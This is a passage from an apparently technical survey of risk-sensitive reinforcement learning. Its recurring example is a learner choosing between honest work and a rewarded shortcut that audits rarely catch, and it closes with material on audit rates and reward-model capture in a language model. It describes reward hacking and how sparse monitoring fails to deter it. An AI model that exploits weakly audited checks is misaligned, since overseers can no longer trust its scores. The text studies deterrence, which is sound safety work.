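| Fine | Weight on the audit, CVaR at α = 0.1 | Weight on the audit, entropic at k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 5% |
| 30 | 20% | 29% |
| 60 | 20% | 89% |

This weighting is attractive if the fine measures real harm, since the learner gives little extra weight to small losses and much more to ruinous ones. It is awkward if somebody just picked the fine, because the entropic deduction can grow much faster than the fine does. Doubling the fine from 30 to 60 doubles the expected fine from 0.6 to 1.2 but raises the entropic deduction from 3.2 to 22.

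### Why the units of reward matter

Adding the same amount to every return adds that amount to the objective and leaves the ranking of policies alone. Multiplying every return by a constant c does not:

J at strength k of cR = c × (J at strength c × k of R).

Suppose a designer sets k = 0.02 and F = 30, so that the shortcut is worth 1.18 and honest work is worth 1. A colleague then multiplies all the rewards by five, including the fine. The task is the same, but the effective k is now 0.1. The shortcut is now worth 5 × (−1.23), or about −6.2, and honest work is worth 5.

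CVaR doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all returns by five multiplies every policy's CVaR by five. Scaling in this way is one of the requirements for a "coherent" risk measure, which CVaR is and the entropic measure is not. The difference matters most when the scale of the reward is arbitrary, as it is for many learned reward models. Under the entropic measure, an algorithm that rescales rewards during training also changes its risk aversion.

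Jonnalagadda and colleagues suggest choosing k in proportion to a risk-neutral policy's average return divided by the variance of that return, with a factor of at most 1. This corrects for units, since multiplying rewards by five divides the suggested k by five. For a policy that always takes the shortcut at F = 30, the largest k the rule allows is 1.4/17.64, or 0.079, which is enough to make honest work the better choice. But the designer has to estimate the variance from samples, and a sample without fines has zero variance, which leaves the rule undefined. The suggested k also changes if the designer adds a constant to every reward, although that shouldn't affect attitudes to risk.

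### The gradient and its weights

To train a policy on this objective, write M for E[exp(−kR)], so that J = −(1/k) × log M. The gradient then takes three steps:

1. Differentiating the logarithm gives ∇J = −(1/k) × ∇M / M.
2. The policy changes M only by changing how likely each rollout is, so ∇M = E[exp(−kR) × ∇ log π].
3. Putting these together, ∇J = −(1/k) × E[w × ∇ log π], with the weight w = exp(−kR)/M.

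These are the adversary's weights, scaled to average 1. Since ∇ log π averages zero, subtracting a constant from w doesn't change the update on average, so the update can use (1 − w)/k as the advantage. For small k, this is close to the ordinary advantage, R minus the average return. For larger k, the advantage still can't exceed 1/k for even the best rollout, but it can be a very large negative number for a bad one.

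Take a batch of 50 honest rollouts and 50 shortcuts, one of them fined, with F = 30 and k = 0.1:

| Rollouts | Return | Advantage, plain average | Advantage, entropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 honest | 1 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 49 unpunished shortcuts | 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 fined shortcut | −28 | −29.2 | −151.5 |
| Sum over all 50 shortcuts | | 10 | −55.6 |

The plain average pushes the policy towards the shortcut, while the entropic objective pushes it away. This effect comes entirely from the one fine, since an unpunished shortcut still has a larger advantage than an honest rollout. In the 36% of such batches where no audit catches a shortcut, the advantages are about +0.5 for shortcuts and −0.5 for honest rollouts, so the update favours the shortcut, as it would under a plain average.

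CVaR at α = 0.1 gives no training signal to a policy that splits its time between abstaining and honest work. The entropic update gives honest work an advantage of +0.5 and abstaining an advantage of −0.5, so the policy keeps improving.

### When one rollout outweighs the rest

The exponential weights that let a fine influence the update can also let it dominate. In the batch above, where the fine is 30, the fined rollout has 16% of the total weight. If the fine is 60, it has 79%. The effective sample size, a common measure of how much information a weighted sample contains, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weight shares. It is about 30 with the fine of 30, and 1.6 with the fine of 60. In the second case, the learner collects 100 rollouts but in effect learns from one or two. The next batch may have no fine and push the learner in the opposite direction.

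More data helps, but *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) finds that the number of episodes needed to identify the best policy grows exponentially, as e^(kG), where G is the largest total reward available. If we take the fine as G in the audit example, then at k = 0.1 this factor is 20 for a fine of 30 and 403 for a fine of 60. The corresponding factor for CVaR, 1/α, does not depend on the size of the fine.

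The logarithm causes a different problem for any algorithm that estimates the objective's value. A learner can average exp(−kR) over its rollouts without bias, but taking the logarithm of the result gives a value that is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave. Multiplying by −1/k then makes the estimate too high. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that this bias is always optimistic for a risk-averse learner and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of rollouts m increases.

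Eight trials of the shortcut at F = 30 and k = 0.1 show how large the bias can be. The trials include no fine 85% of the time, and the estimate is then 2. With one fine, it is −10.2. The mean estimate over all possible samples is 0.12, compared with the true value of −1.23. With 64 trials, the mean estimate is −0.96. A designer who adopts the entropic objective for safety therefore gets estimates that, on average, make risky options look safer than they are, especially when samples are small.

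### Caution over many steps

Most reinforcement learning methods avoid simulating whole episodes by learning a value for each state, the return to expect from there on. They rely on a Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value through the reward for the next step and the value of the state that follows. The entropic objective has one too. Because exp(−k(r + V)) equals exp(−kr) × exp(−kV), the reward already received factors out, and

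V(s) = r − (1/k) × log E[exp(−kV(s′))],

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. The strength k stays the same throughout the episode, unlike the caution of a CVaR learner. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* notes that, among objectives based on a utility function, only the entropic family is dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan that looks best at the start continues to look best later.

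With discounting, the exact recursion for the whole return, the static objective, needs a risk aversion that decays over time. Many algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If R₁ is the discounted return from the next step onwards, the whole return is r + γR₁. By the scaling rule, the entropic value of γR₁ at strength k is γ times the entropic value of R₁ at strength γk. The step after that uses γ²k, and so on. Jaquette showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that the best policy for the static objective need not be stationary, meaning that it may choose different actions in the same situation at different times.

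Suppose an agent faces the three options of the audit example at every step, with F = 30, γ = 0.9 and k = 0.1. Under the static objective, the agent should work honestly for the first 11 steps. By the 12th step, its risk aversion has fallen below 0.0325, and from then on it should take the shortcut. This happens because a fine that far ahead is worth less than 10 in today's terms, and exponential utility weights small losses almost as an average does.

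The nested alternative applies the certainty equivalent at every step with the same k. Porteus proposed a version in 1975, and several papers from 2026 use one, including *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*. Versions put the discount either inside or outside the logarithm, which amounts to using γk or k, respectively, at each step. The nested objective has a single stationary Bellman equation with a unique solution, so ordinary dynamic programming works. In the repeated audit example, the nested agent works honestly at every step.

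Maximising the nested value no longer optimises the risk of the total return, however. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, and Jonnalagadda and colleagues both prove that for a risk-averse learner the nested value is never higher than the static one. Maximising the nested value therefore raises a lower bound on the static value, but that bound can be far below the static value itself. Jonnalagadda and colleagues' worst-case bound on the gap grows in proportion to k and, as γ approaches 1, to 1/(1 − γ)³.

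The two objectives can also rank policies differently. Thoppe and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options a and b. Option a gives no immediate reward, then a reward of 4 with probability 1/2. Option b gives an immediate reward of 0.5, then a reward of 4 with probability 1/4. Without discounting, the expected reward is 2 for a and 1.5 for b. At k = 1, b is better under the nested objective at every discount factor, because its reward of 0.5 is certain. For γ close enough to 1, always choosing a is better under the static objective, and the ratio between the two policies' expected exponential losses grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Over a long horizon, the decaying risk level passes through every value from 1 down to 0, and the static objective in effect averages each option's value over all of them. Option a's advantage at the lower levels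 is larger than its disadvantage at the higher ones.

Which objective is better depends on why the designer is discounting. If γ only serves to stabilize the algorithm, there is no reason for caution to fade, and the nested version makes more sense. If later losses really matter less, the static version reflects that preference and the nested one is too cautious. The two values are equal when there is no discounting, as when a language model writes one response and receives one score at the end. Thoppe and colleagues also show that the best values of the two objectives converge as γ approaches 1 in problems with non-negative rewards where every policy eventually reaches an end state.

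### Keeping the exponentials under control

In practice, the first obstacle is often numerical. A learner can avoid the biased logarithm by learning the exponentiated value exp(−kV) directly, but this value may be too large or too small for a neural network to represent. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrates this on CartPole, a simple task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Networks were trained on exponentiated values at four risk settings, from strongly risk-averse to strongly risk-seeking, and only one setting produced the best policy.

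Granados and Pacheco's remedy, rsEAC, has the network output the logarithm of the exponentiated value. The gradient of the training error still contains a factor e^x × (e^x − e^y), where x is the network's current output and y is its target. They split this factor into a remainder that lies between −1 and 1 and a single exponential that causes all the instability. They then subtract a constant from the exponent and clip the result. With these changes, the network learned the best policy at all four settings. CartPole has no random outcomes, so the experiment could test whether training was stable but not whether the policy was cautious.

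They also derived a policy gradient that doesn't require complete episodes. The exact gradient averages over the states the agent would visit if the adversary made bad outcomes more likely. The practical algorithm uses states from stored experience instead. The proof that this approximation still improves the policy covers only policies with a separate parameter for each state.

To test risk aversion, Granados and Pacheco added random noise to the reward in one region of three simulated robot tasks. Over ten runs per task, rsEAC mostly stayed out of the noisy region and earned returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It beat an earlier exponential method on all three tasks, and a variance-based method on the most complex one, a four-legged robot. But the noise was symmetrical and affected every step in the region, so the agent had plenty of evidence of the danger. A penalty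 that occurs 2% of the time would be a harder test, and clipping might hinder the agent there by limiting the samples that the objective weights most. Granados and Pacheco warn that their stabilisation may not be enough in every setting. When they learned exponentiated values without the stabilisation in a small grid world with a cliff, the values exploded at k = 10 and the agent never reached its goal.

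### Learning the nested value from single transitions

Thoppe and colleagues address the bias in the logarithm for problems small enough to store a separate value for every state-action pair. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action from one observed transition at a time, which doesn't work here because a single transition gives a biased estimate of the logarithm of an average. They propose two alternatives. The first algorithm keeps a second table to estimate the average inside the logarithm, and updates that table faster than the values. The second learns the exponentiated values, for which a single transition gives an unbiased estimate, and takes the logarithm only at the end.

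Both algorithms converge to the solution of Porteus's equation with probability 1. When training samples are independent, the two-table version's error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of updates. The one-table version needs less computation per update, but Thoppe and colleagues proved a comparable rate only for a simplified problem with a single number to learn.

Their example resembles an audit. A safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives a reward of 1, but with probability 1% the risky action leads to a state that gives a reward of −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, that state is worth −100. A risk-neutral agent prefers the risky action, by 0.92 to 0.83. Under the risk-averse solution, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0. The catastrophe has 99.6% of the weight in that calculation, so the agent considers almost only the worst case.

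These are exact solutions, and learning them from experience would be slow. For the algorithm that learns exponentiated values, the target is about 22,000 times as large after a catastrophe as after an ordinary transition.

### A bound that can lose the caution

Jonnalagadda and colleagues, writing in November 2026, tried to make the nested objective practical for larger problems. Their method, the relaxed actor-critic, replaces the awkward logarithm with the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which says that for any distribution q over next states,

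log E_p[e^V] ≥ E_q[V] − KL(q‖p).

Here V is the state's value multiplied by −k, so this is the adversary from before in different units. The two sides are equal only if q is the adversary's best choice, which makes bad next states more likely than they are under the true probabilities p. But the algorithm trains q to predict the transitions it observes, so q moves towards p. In the audit example with F = 30 and k = 0.1, the bound is exact when q gives the audit a probability of 29%, but a well-trained q gives it the true probability of 2%.

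Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that in that case the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates values, becomes an ordinary risk-neutral one with an extra term for the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable it is. This term biases the estimates however much data is used, unless transitions are deterministic. They describe it as a penalty on unpredictable transitions, which is correct in the critic's units, but the policy uses the critic's output divided by −k, which turns the penalty into a bonus. With γ close to 1, the unpredictability of the audit would add about 0.98 to the shortcut's average of 1.4, giving 2.4, compared with −1.23 under the nested objective.

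This describes a perfectly trained q, and the agents in the experiments may have been far from that point. They still behaved as intended. In CliffWalking, where an agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal, the risk-averse agent (k = 0.01) stayed furthest from the edge. Its path averaged 17.0 steps over five runs, compared with 15.5 for the risk-neutral agent and 15.0 for the risk-seeking one. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a risk-neutral controller drove an adult patient's blood glucose to a fatal low, while the risk-averse one kept it stable. It is unclear how much of this caution came from exponential utility, because under the method's theory the critic should be nearly risk-neutral in the limit.

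In a third test, Jonnalagadda and colleagues had the agents invest in ten large American companies and the rest of the market. They trained the agents on prices from 2013 to 2019 and selected k = 0.01 using data from 2020. From 2021 to 2023, the risk-neutral version lost 90%, while the version with k = 0.01 gained 22% and never fell more than 23% from a peak. DSAC-CVaR, a competing method that learns the whole distribution of returns and then applies CVaR to it, gained 47% and never fell more than 19% from a peak.

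## Distributional reinforcement learning: keeping the rare outcome in view

DSAC-CVaR is an example of distributional reinforcement learning. An ordinary critic stores only the expected return of each action, so it can't distinguish a guaranteed return of 1.4 from a shortcut with a 98% chance of 2 and a 2% chance of −28. A distributional critic can distinguish them because it stores the possible returns and their probabilities.

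### Learning a distribution from experience

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, based their method on a version of the Bellman equation for whole distributions:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′).

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. To update its estimate, the critic takes its stored distribution of returns for the next state and action, multiplies each return by the discount factor γ and adds the reward r. Over many transitions, the estimate becomes a mixture of the resulting distributions.

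Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeating this update leads to the true distribution if the policy stays fixed. If the policy improves at the same time, the average still converges but the distribution may not. With a fine of 50, for example, the shortcut and honest work both average 1, so a risk-neutral policy may switch between them. The distribution that the critic passes back to earlier states then switches too, between a certain 1 and a gamble with a 2% chance of −48.

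A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm needs a simplified form. C51, Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, fixes 51 possible returns, or bins, and learns the probability of each. An updated return usually falls between two bins, so the algorithm splits its probability between them. If the bins are 2 apart, it assigns half the probability of a return of −27 to −28 and half to −26. This preserves the average but increases the spread. The designer also has to know the range of returns in advance. If the bins run from −50 to 50, a fine of 60 gives a return of −58, which the critic records as −50.

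QR-DQN fixes the probabilities instead and learns the returns. With N quantiles, it estimates the return at the levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on, and each estimate stands for an equal share of the outcomes. It learns them with the quantile loss. For an estimate z at level u and an observed return y, the loss is

u × (y − z) if y is at least z, and (1 − u) × (z − y) if y is lower.

Each return above the estimate raises z by u step sizes, and each return below it lowers z by 1 − u step sizes. The two balance when a fraction u of the returns is below z. (Most implementations smooth the loss when z and y are close.)

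With F = 30, a step size of 1 and an estimate of 0 for the shortcut's quantile at level 0.01, an unpunished shortcut raises the estimate by 0.01 and a fined one lowers it by 0.99. Over 50 shortcuts with one fine, the estimate changes by 49 × 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.5, so it falls towards −28, the correct value. At level 0.05, the same 50 shortcuts change the estimate by 49 × 0.05 − 0.95 = +1.5, so it rises towards 2, which is also correct.

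A fine of 300 would lower the estimate at level 0.01 by the same 0.99, so a single extreme return can't distort the critic's estimates the way it can with exponential weights. But the critic is slow to learn how bad the worst outcome is. At this step size, it takes about 2,800 shortcuts to move the estimate from 0 to −28.

### How many quantiles a 2% event needs

Evenly spaced quantiles can miss a rare fine completely, even after unlimited training. With 20 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.025, where the shortcut's return is 2 because audits catch only 2% of shortcuts. The table shows what a perfectly trained critic would store for the shortcut at F = 30, where the true average is 1.4 and the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −4.

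| Quantiles | Lowest level | Quantiles at −28 | Average | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.4 | −4 |

With 10 or 20 quantiles, the critic has no record of the fine, so no choice of α helps. Even a risk-neutral learner does worse than it would with an ordinary critic. At F = 60, it would value the shortcut at 2 instead of 0.8 and wrongly prefer it to honest work. With 30 quantiles, the critic records the fine but gives it a probability of 1/30, or 3.3%, which makes the learner too cautious. In general, the critic needs more than 1/(2p) quantiles to register an event of probability p, which means more than 25 for the audit and more than 500 for a one-in-a-thousand event.

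Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed grid. Their network, IQN, takes any level u as an input and returns an estimate for it. Each training update uses a few levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. They found that eight were enough for most of the benefit on Atari video games. But if the fine occurs 2% of the time, 85% of updates with eight levels will draw none below 0.02, and so will not train the part of the curve that contains the fine.

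### A distribution is not yet caution

An agent whose critic has learned the exact distribution of returns will still take the shortcut at F = 30 if it ranks actions by their average return. C51 and QR-DQN rank actions this way. Researchers adopted them because learning the distribution raised average scores, and the version of IQN that Dabney and colleagues ran on all 57 games in their benchmark was also risk-neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the risk measure as a separate step, since the designer still needs a principled way to turn the learned distribution into an objective.

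Averaging IQN's estimates over levels drawn between 0 and 1 gives the ordinary expected return, and averaging them over levels between 0 and α gives CVaR. At α = 0.1, a fifth of the levels fall below 0.02, where the estimate is −28, and the estimate for the rest is 2. The average is −4, so the agent chooses honest work. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same method to costs, where the bad outcomes are at the top of the distribution, so it draws levels between α and 1.

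Sampling the levels differently produces other attitudes to risk. Dabney and colleagues also tried a rule by Wang that converts each level to a position on a normal curve, moves it down by a fixed amount and converts it back. A shift of 0.75 standard deviations gives the audit a weight of 9.6% and the shortcut a value of about −0.9. Unlike CVaR, this rule gives some weight to even the best outcomes.

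In tests on six Atari games, the two risk-averse versions of IQN scored much higher than the risk-neutral one on *Asterix* and *Assault*, while CVaR at α = 0.1 scored somewhat lower on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. Risk aversion should not normally raise average scores, which are what these tests measured. Dabney and colleagues do not settle the reason, but suggest that risk aversion may help an agent stay alive longer, which many games reward. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare penalties.

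### The case for a distributional critic

The CVaR policy gradient learns nothing about fines from a batch that contains none, but a distributional critic retains what it learned from earlier batches. Suppose a critic with bins moves its probabilities 1% of the way towards each new outcome. One fine raises the stored probability of −28 from 0 to 1%, and each unpunished shortcut then reduces it by a hundredth of its value. At α = 0.1, the shortcut's CVaR is 2 − 300 × (stored probability), which stays below 1 for the next 109 unpunished shortcuts. The chance of that many passing without another fine is only 11%. The stored probability still decays, as any running estimate does, but anything above 1 in 300 is enough to rule out the shortcut.

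The critic can also learn from the good episodes that the CVaR policy gradient discards. It can reuse stored episodes, so one observed fine can contribute to many updates.

A third advantage is that the designer can change α after training. This is exact when the agent makes one decision and receives one return, because the distribution for each action doesn't depend on α. Over several steps, a new α also changes the agent's later actions, but the stored distributions describe the returns from the old actions.

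### Fast driving with fewer crashes

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive fast over rough ground. Crashes and rollovers were uncommon, but they ended a run and could damage the car. RACER trains several C51-style critics and combines their distributions into one. The policy maximises the CVaR of the combined distribution. A separate mechanism starts with a low speed limit and raises it only when the critics predict good returns even in the tail.

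On a real figure-eight course, a standard method called soft actor-critic (SAC) had four failures during training, two of them above 2 metres per second. RACER had two failures, both at lower speeds, and finished with a lap time of 5.2 seconds compared with 5.9. These counts are too small to show much on their own. In simulation, Stachowicz and Levine ran each method five times for 250,000 steps:

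| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without its treatment of missing data | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Varying α separates the effect of caution from the rest of the design. Training on the worst 10% of returns made the car faster than training on the average, with far fewer rollovers. At 5% or less, speed fell sharply. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that SAC drives more slowly because its critic minimises squared errors, which makes it very sensitive to outliers such as crashes. A rival method assumed normally distributed returns, so it could not represent crashes as a separate group of outcomes. It trained unstably and had 445 rollovers on bumpy ground.

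This is good evidence that caution about a learned distribution can prevent rare failures without making the agent timid. It is weaker evidence about audits, because every rollover ended the episode with a reward of zero, which gave the critics dozens or hundreds of clearly marked failures to learn from. How the car drove is also only an indirect test of whether the critics estimated the probability of a crash correctly.

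### What the critic cannot know

If a learner has tried the shortcut 20 times without a fine, the observed returns don't show what happens one time in a hundred. An IQN critic will still give an estimate for level 0.01, but the estimate depends on how the network extends its curve beyond the data. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) addresses a related problem in financial trading, where few of the randomly drawn levels fall in the tail when α is small. Its method adjusts the draws to keep enough of them there. This makes the CVaR estimate less noisy, but it requires more samples from the critic and adds no data about market crashes.

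Errors in the tail also spread to earlier states, because the critic learns from its own predictions. The critic with 30 quantiles stores the 2% chance of a fine as 3.3%. Suppose an earlier state leads to the shortcut 60% of the time and to honest work otherwise. The true chance of a fine from there is 1.2%, too small for 30 quantiles to represent. But the critic calculates 60% of 3.3%, or 2%, and stores that as 3.3%, nearly three times the true figure. Using more quantiles reduces the problem. It doesn't arise when a system produces one response and receives one score, because there is no later state to predict from.

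Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution describes chance in the environment, not the learner's uncertainty about it. After 20 unpunished shortcuts, an ideal critic fitted to the data would assign probability 1 to a return of 2, with no sign that 20 is a small sample. RACER addresses this with its several critics, which start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to match where there is plenty of data and differ elsewhere. In one simulated rollover, only one critic gave the failure a noticeable probability.

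Combining the distributions before applying CVaR gives such a warning more weight. Suppose one of five critics gives the audit a 20% chance and the other four give it none. The combined distribution has a 4% chance of a fine and a CVaR of −10 at α = 0.1, whereas averaging the five CVaRs would give −4. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the combined value never exceeds the average, so disagreement can only make the agent more cautious. As the table shows, rollovers increased considerably without this part of the method.

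However, the critics' estimates can't reflect a danger that none of them has learned. RACER also trains the critics to be uncertain about actions outside the current speed limit, which works because lower speeds are known to be safer. A designer who wants to discourage shortcuts may have no such simple measure of danger.

### The best tail at every step is not the best tail overall

Dabney and colleagues apply the same α whenever the agent chooses an action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves that this can lead to a policy that is best for neither static nor nested CVaR.

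In one of their examples, with α = 0.1, an agent has an 80% chance of receiving 1, which ends the episode. Otherwise it receives nothing and chooses between a certain 0.01 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. At that point the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the agent takes the certain 0.01. Across all episodes, the worst 10% of its returns average 0.01. If it always took the gamble, only 4% of episodes would return 0, and the CVaR would be (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.6.

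The agent goes wrong because it keeps α at 0.1 for the second choice, which only an unlucky fifth of episodes reach. The worst tenth of all episodes is the worst half of that fifth, so α should be 0.5 there. With α still at 0.1, the agent plans for the worst 2% of all episodes instead of the worst 10%.

Lim and Malik solve this by tracking a threshold, which starts at the α-quantile of the whole return and falls as the agent collects rewards. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. In the example, the threshold is 1. The gamble falls short by 0.2 on average and the certain payment by 0.99, so the agent gambles.

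The remedy improved CVaR in a simple three-step task and in a task of deciding when to exercise stock options, with both simulated and real prices. On *Asterix*, the original method did worse than a risk-neutral agent even on CVaR at α = 0.25, the measure it was trained to improve. Lim and Malik did not prove that their algorithm always converges, and their theory covers only cases in which the best policy doesn't need to depend on past rewards.

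Several later papers aim to close these gaps. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) proposes Trajectory Q-Learning, an algorithm with a proof of convergence. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, improve an older method that adds the running total of rewards to the state but gives the agent no signal until the end of the episode. Their method rewards the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall below the threshold. They prove that the exact update converges, and one training run gives policies for every α. The running total can take any value, so their practical algorithms round it to a grid, which adds an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer.

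Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, extend the correction to weighted mixtures of CVaRs and to tasks with continuous actions. They prove convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions, and report that their algorithms consistently beat existing risk-sensitive methods. One of their tests resembles an audit. At each step where the agent exceeds a speed limit, it has a 10% chance of losing 70 points, so an agent that speeds for 22 steps has a 90% chance of at least one penalty. Speeding for a whole episode is therefore almost certain to be punished, unlike taking a shortcut with a 2% audit rate.

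The original method may still be good enough in practice. Stachowicz and Levine knew that CVaR is inconsistent over time and used a fixed α anyway. The error also disappears when there is only one decision, as in the basic audit example.

### Supplying the missing tail

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate outcomes worse than any in the data. Statisticians use it to predict floods higher than those on record. They choose a high threshold and fit a curve to the amounts by which past floods exceeded it. In the usual model, the probability that a loss already past the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

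(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. A critic could fit this curve to its worst returns and use it to calculate CVaR beyond them.

This makes sense when moderate losses give information about extreme ones, as small skids might about a crash. But every unpunished shortcut returns exactly 2, so before the first fine, the shortcut's returns contain no variation from which to estimate a return of −28.

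*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) has the agent collect the missing data instead. For an action tried n times, the method moves c/√n of probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible return, where c is a constant the designer chooses. A rarely tried action therefore looks better than the data suggest, and the agent tries it again. As n grows, the correction fades and the agent's choices reflect the CVaR it has learned. Keramati and colleagues prove that the method gives optimistic estimates of CVaR for a fixed policy in small problems, but not that an agent using it to improve its policy will find the best one.

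They compared this with ordinary random exploration in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, after tuning both methods on a different patient. Over ten runs each, the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood glucose fell from 11.2% with random exploration to 4.2% for one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another and from 3.3% to 1.7% for a third. The agent deliberately explored uncertain actions, yet had fewer of these episodes because it found a safe policy sooner.

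Optimism counteracts the hot stove effect because an agent that fails at a worthwhile task the first time will try again. When the penalty is a rare fine, optimism can be expensive. With F = 30, α = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the agent underestimates the shortcut's 2% chance of a fine by 0.5/√n. If fines arrive at their true rate, the shortcut keeps looking better than honest work until the agent has taken it about 900 times and paid about 18 fines. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

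## The case for changing the audits instead

CVaR and exponential utility change what the learner maximises, and a distributional critic gives them more information about the returns. The opposing view is that the learner should keep maximising the average return. At F = 60, honest work already has the higher average return, so the objective doesn't explain why a learner takes the shortcut. Either the learner encounters the fine too rarely, or the training update removes most of the fine's effect. The designer should then audit more often, choose better which rollouts to audit, or fix the update.

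*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that an automatic check can't distinguish correct responses from the errors it accepts, so training can raise the check's score while correctness falls. Audits add the missing information, but their coverage and the strength of their corrections limit how much they help. A risk-sensitive objective can only give more weight to penalties that an audit has already imposed.

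### Becker's trade between audits and fines

The standard argument for rare audits with large fines comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when doing so gives them more expected utility than their alternatives. For a risk-neutral offender, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the incentive to offend unchanged. Policing is expensive, while a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to lower the probability almost to zero and raise the fine to match. The argument is stronger for risk-averse offenders, because the larger fine deters them more. Becker knew that people with judicial experience tended to believe that certainty deters better than severity, but in his model this is true only of offenders who like risk.

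A risk-neutral learner that knew the true averages would behave as Becker describes. A learner that goes by samples does not. The expected fine is 1.2 in every row of this table, so the shortcut always averages 0.8 and honest work always pays 1:

| Audit probability | Fine | Chance of no audit in 8 shortcuts | Chance that 64 shortcuts average more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 | 85% | 63% |
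| 0.05 | 24 | 66% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 17% | 24% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

The comparison overstates the advantage of frequent audits, because they require more auditing. At p = 0.2, 64 shortcuts involve about 13 audits, while at p = 0.02 they involve about one. If the learner with rare audits takes 640 shortcuts, it also faces about 13 audits, and its chance of still preferring the shortcut falls to 27%. Each audit is about equally informative in both cases. Frequent audits help because the learner gets this evidence before hundreds of unpunished shortcuts have changed its policy.

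### People under rare and frequent fines

People who learn from experience depart from Becker's rule in the same direction. *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which 816 people in all repeatedly faced temptations to break a rule. Frequent inspections with small fines prevented more violations than rare inspections with large fines of the same expected value. The difference was greater when the rare inspections were rarer and vanished at moderate inspection rates. It persisted when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance.

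Earlier experiments had favoured severe punishment, but Teodorescu and colleagues point out that participants in those experiments had usually read the odds and made a single choice. This fits the description–experience gap.

When agents rely on small samples of past outcomes, rare, severe fines can deter them less than frequent, small ones, even if they have no preference for risk. In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) simulated agents that judge each option partly by its average so far and partly by a small sample of past outcomes. Breaking the rule saved an agent 2 points, and the expected fine was always 3. The enforcer punished every violation it detected until it had used up a fixed number of punishments. Agents broke the rule 11% of the time with 90% detection, 29% with 30% detection, and 54% with 10% detection and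 a fine of 30. Becker's explanation, a preference for risk, doesn't apply to these agents because they valued points linearly.

A large fine might still deter people if they took it as a sign of close monitoring. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested this with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for a charity, knowing the fine but not the probability of detection. When a participant had set the fine deliberately, enforcers paired larger fines with more detection. But those who could take the money estimated roughly the same probability of detection whatever the fine.

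### The same test on a language model

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested Becker's rule on a policy in training. With probability p, an audit replaced the cheap reward model's score z_p with

R = z_g − F × max(0, z_p − z_g − τ).

Here z_g is the "gold" score, an average from two larger reward models. The tolerance τ is the 90th percentile of the gap z_p − z_g before reinforcement learning began. The deduction grows with the unearned score, unlike the fixed fine in the audit example.

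Wang and colleagues held p × F at 1 and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 updates, with three runs at each of three audit rates. Audits feed the gold score into training, so it was no longer a neutral measure of quality. Two judge models from another family therefore compared the trained model's responses to 300 prompts with responses from before reinforcement learning. The capture index is the share of the gain in the cheap score that is not matched by a gain in the gold score.

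| Condition | p | F | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
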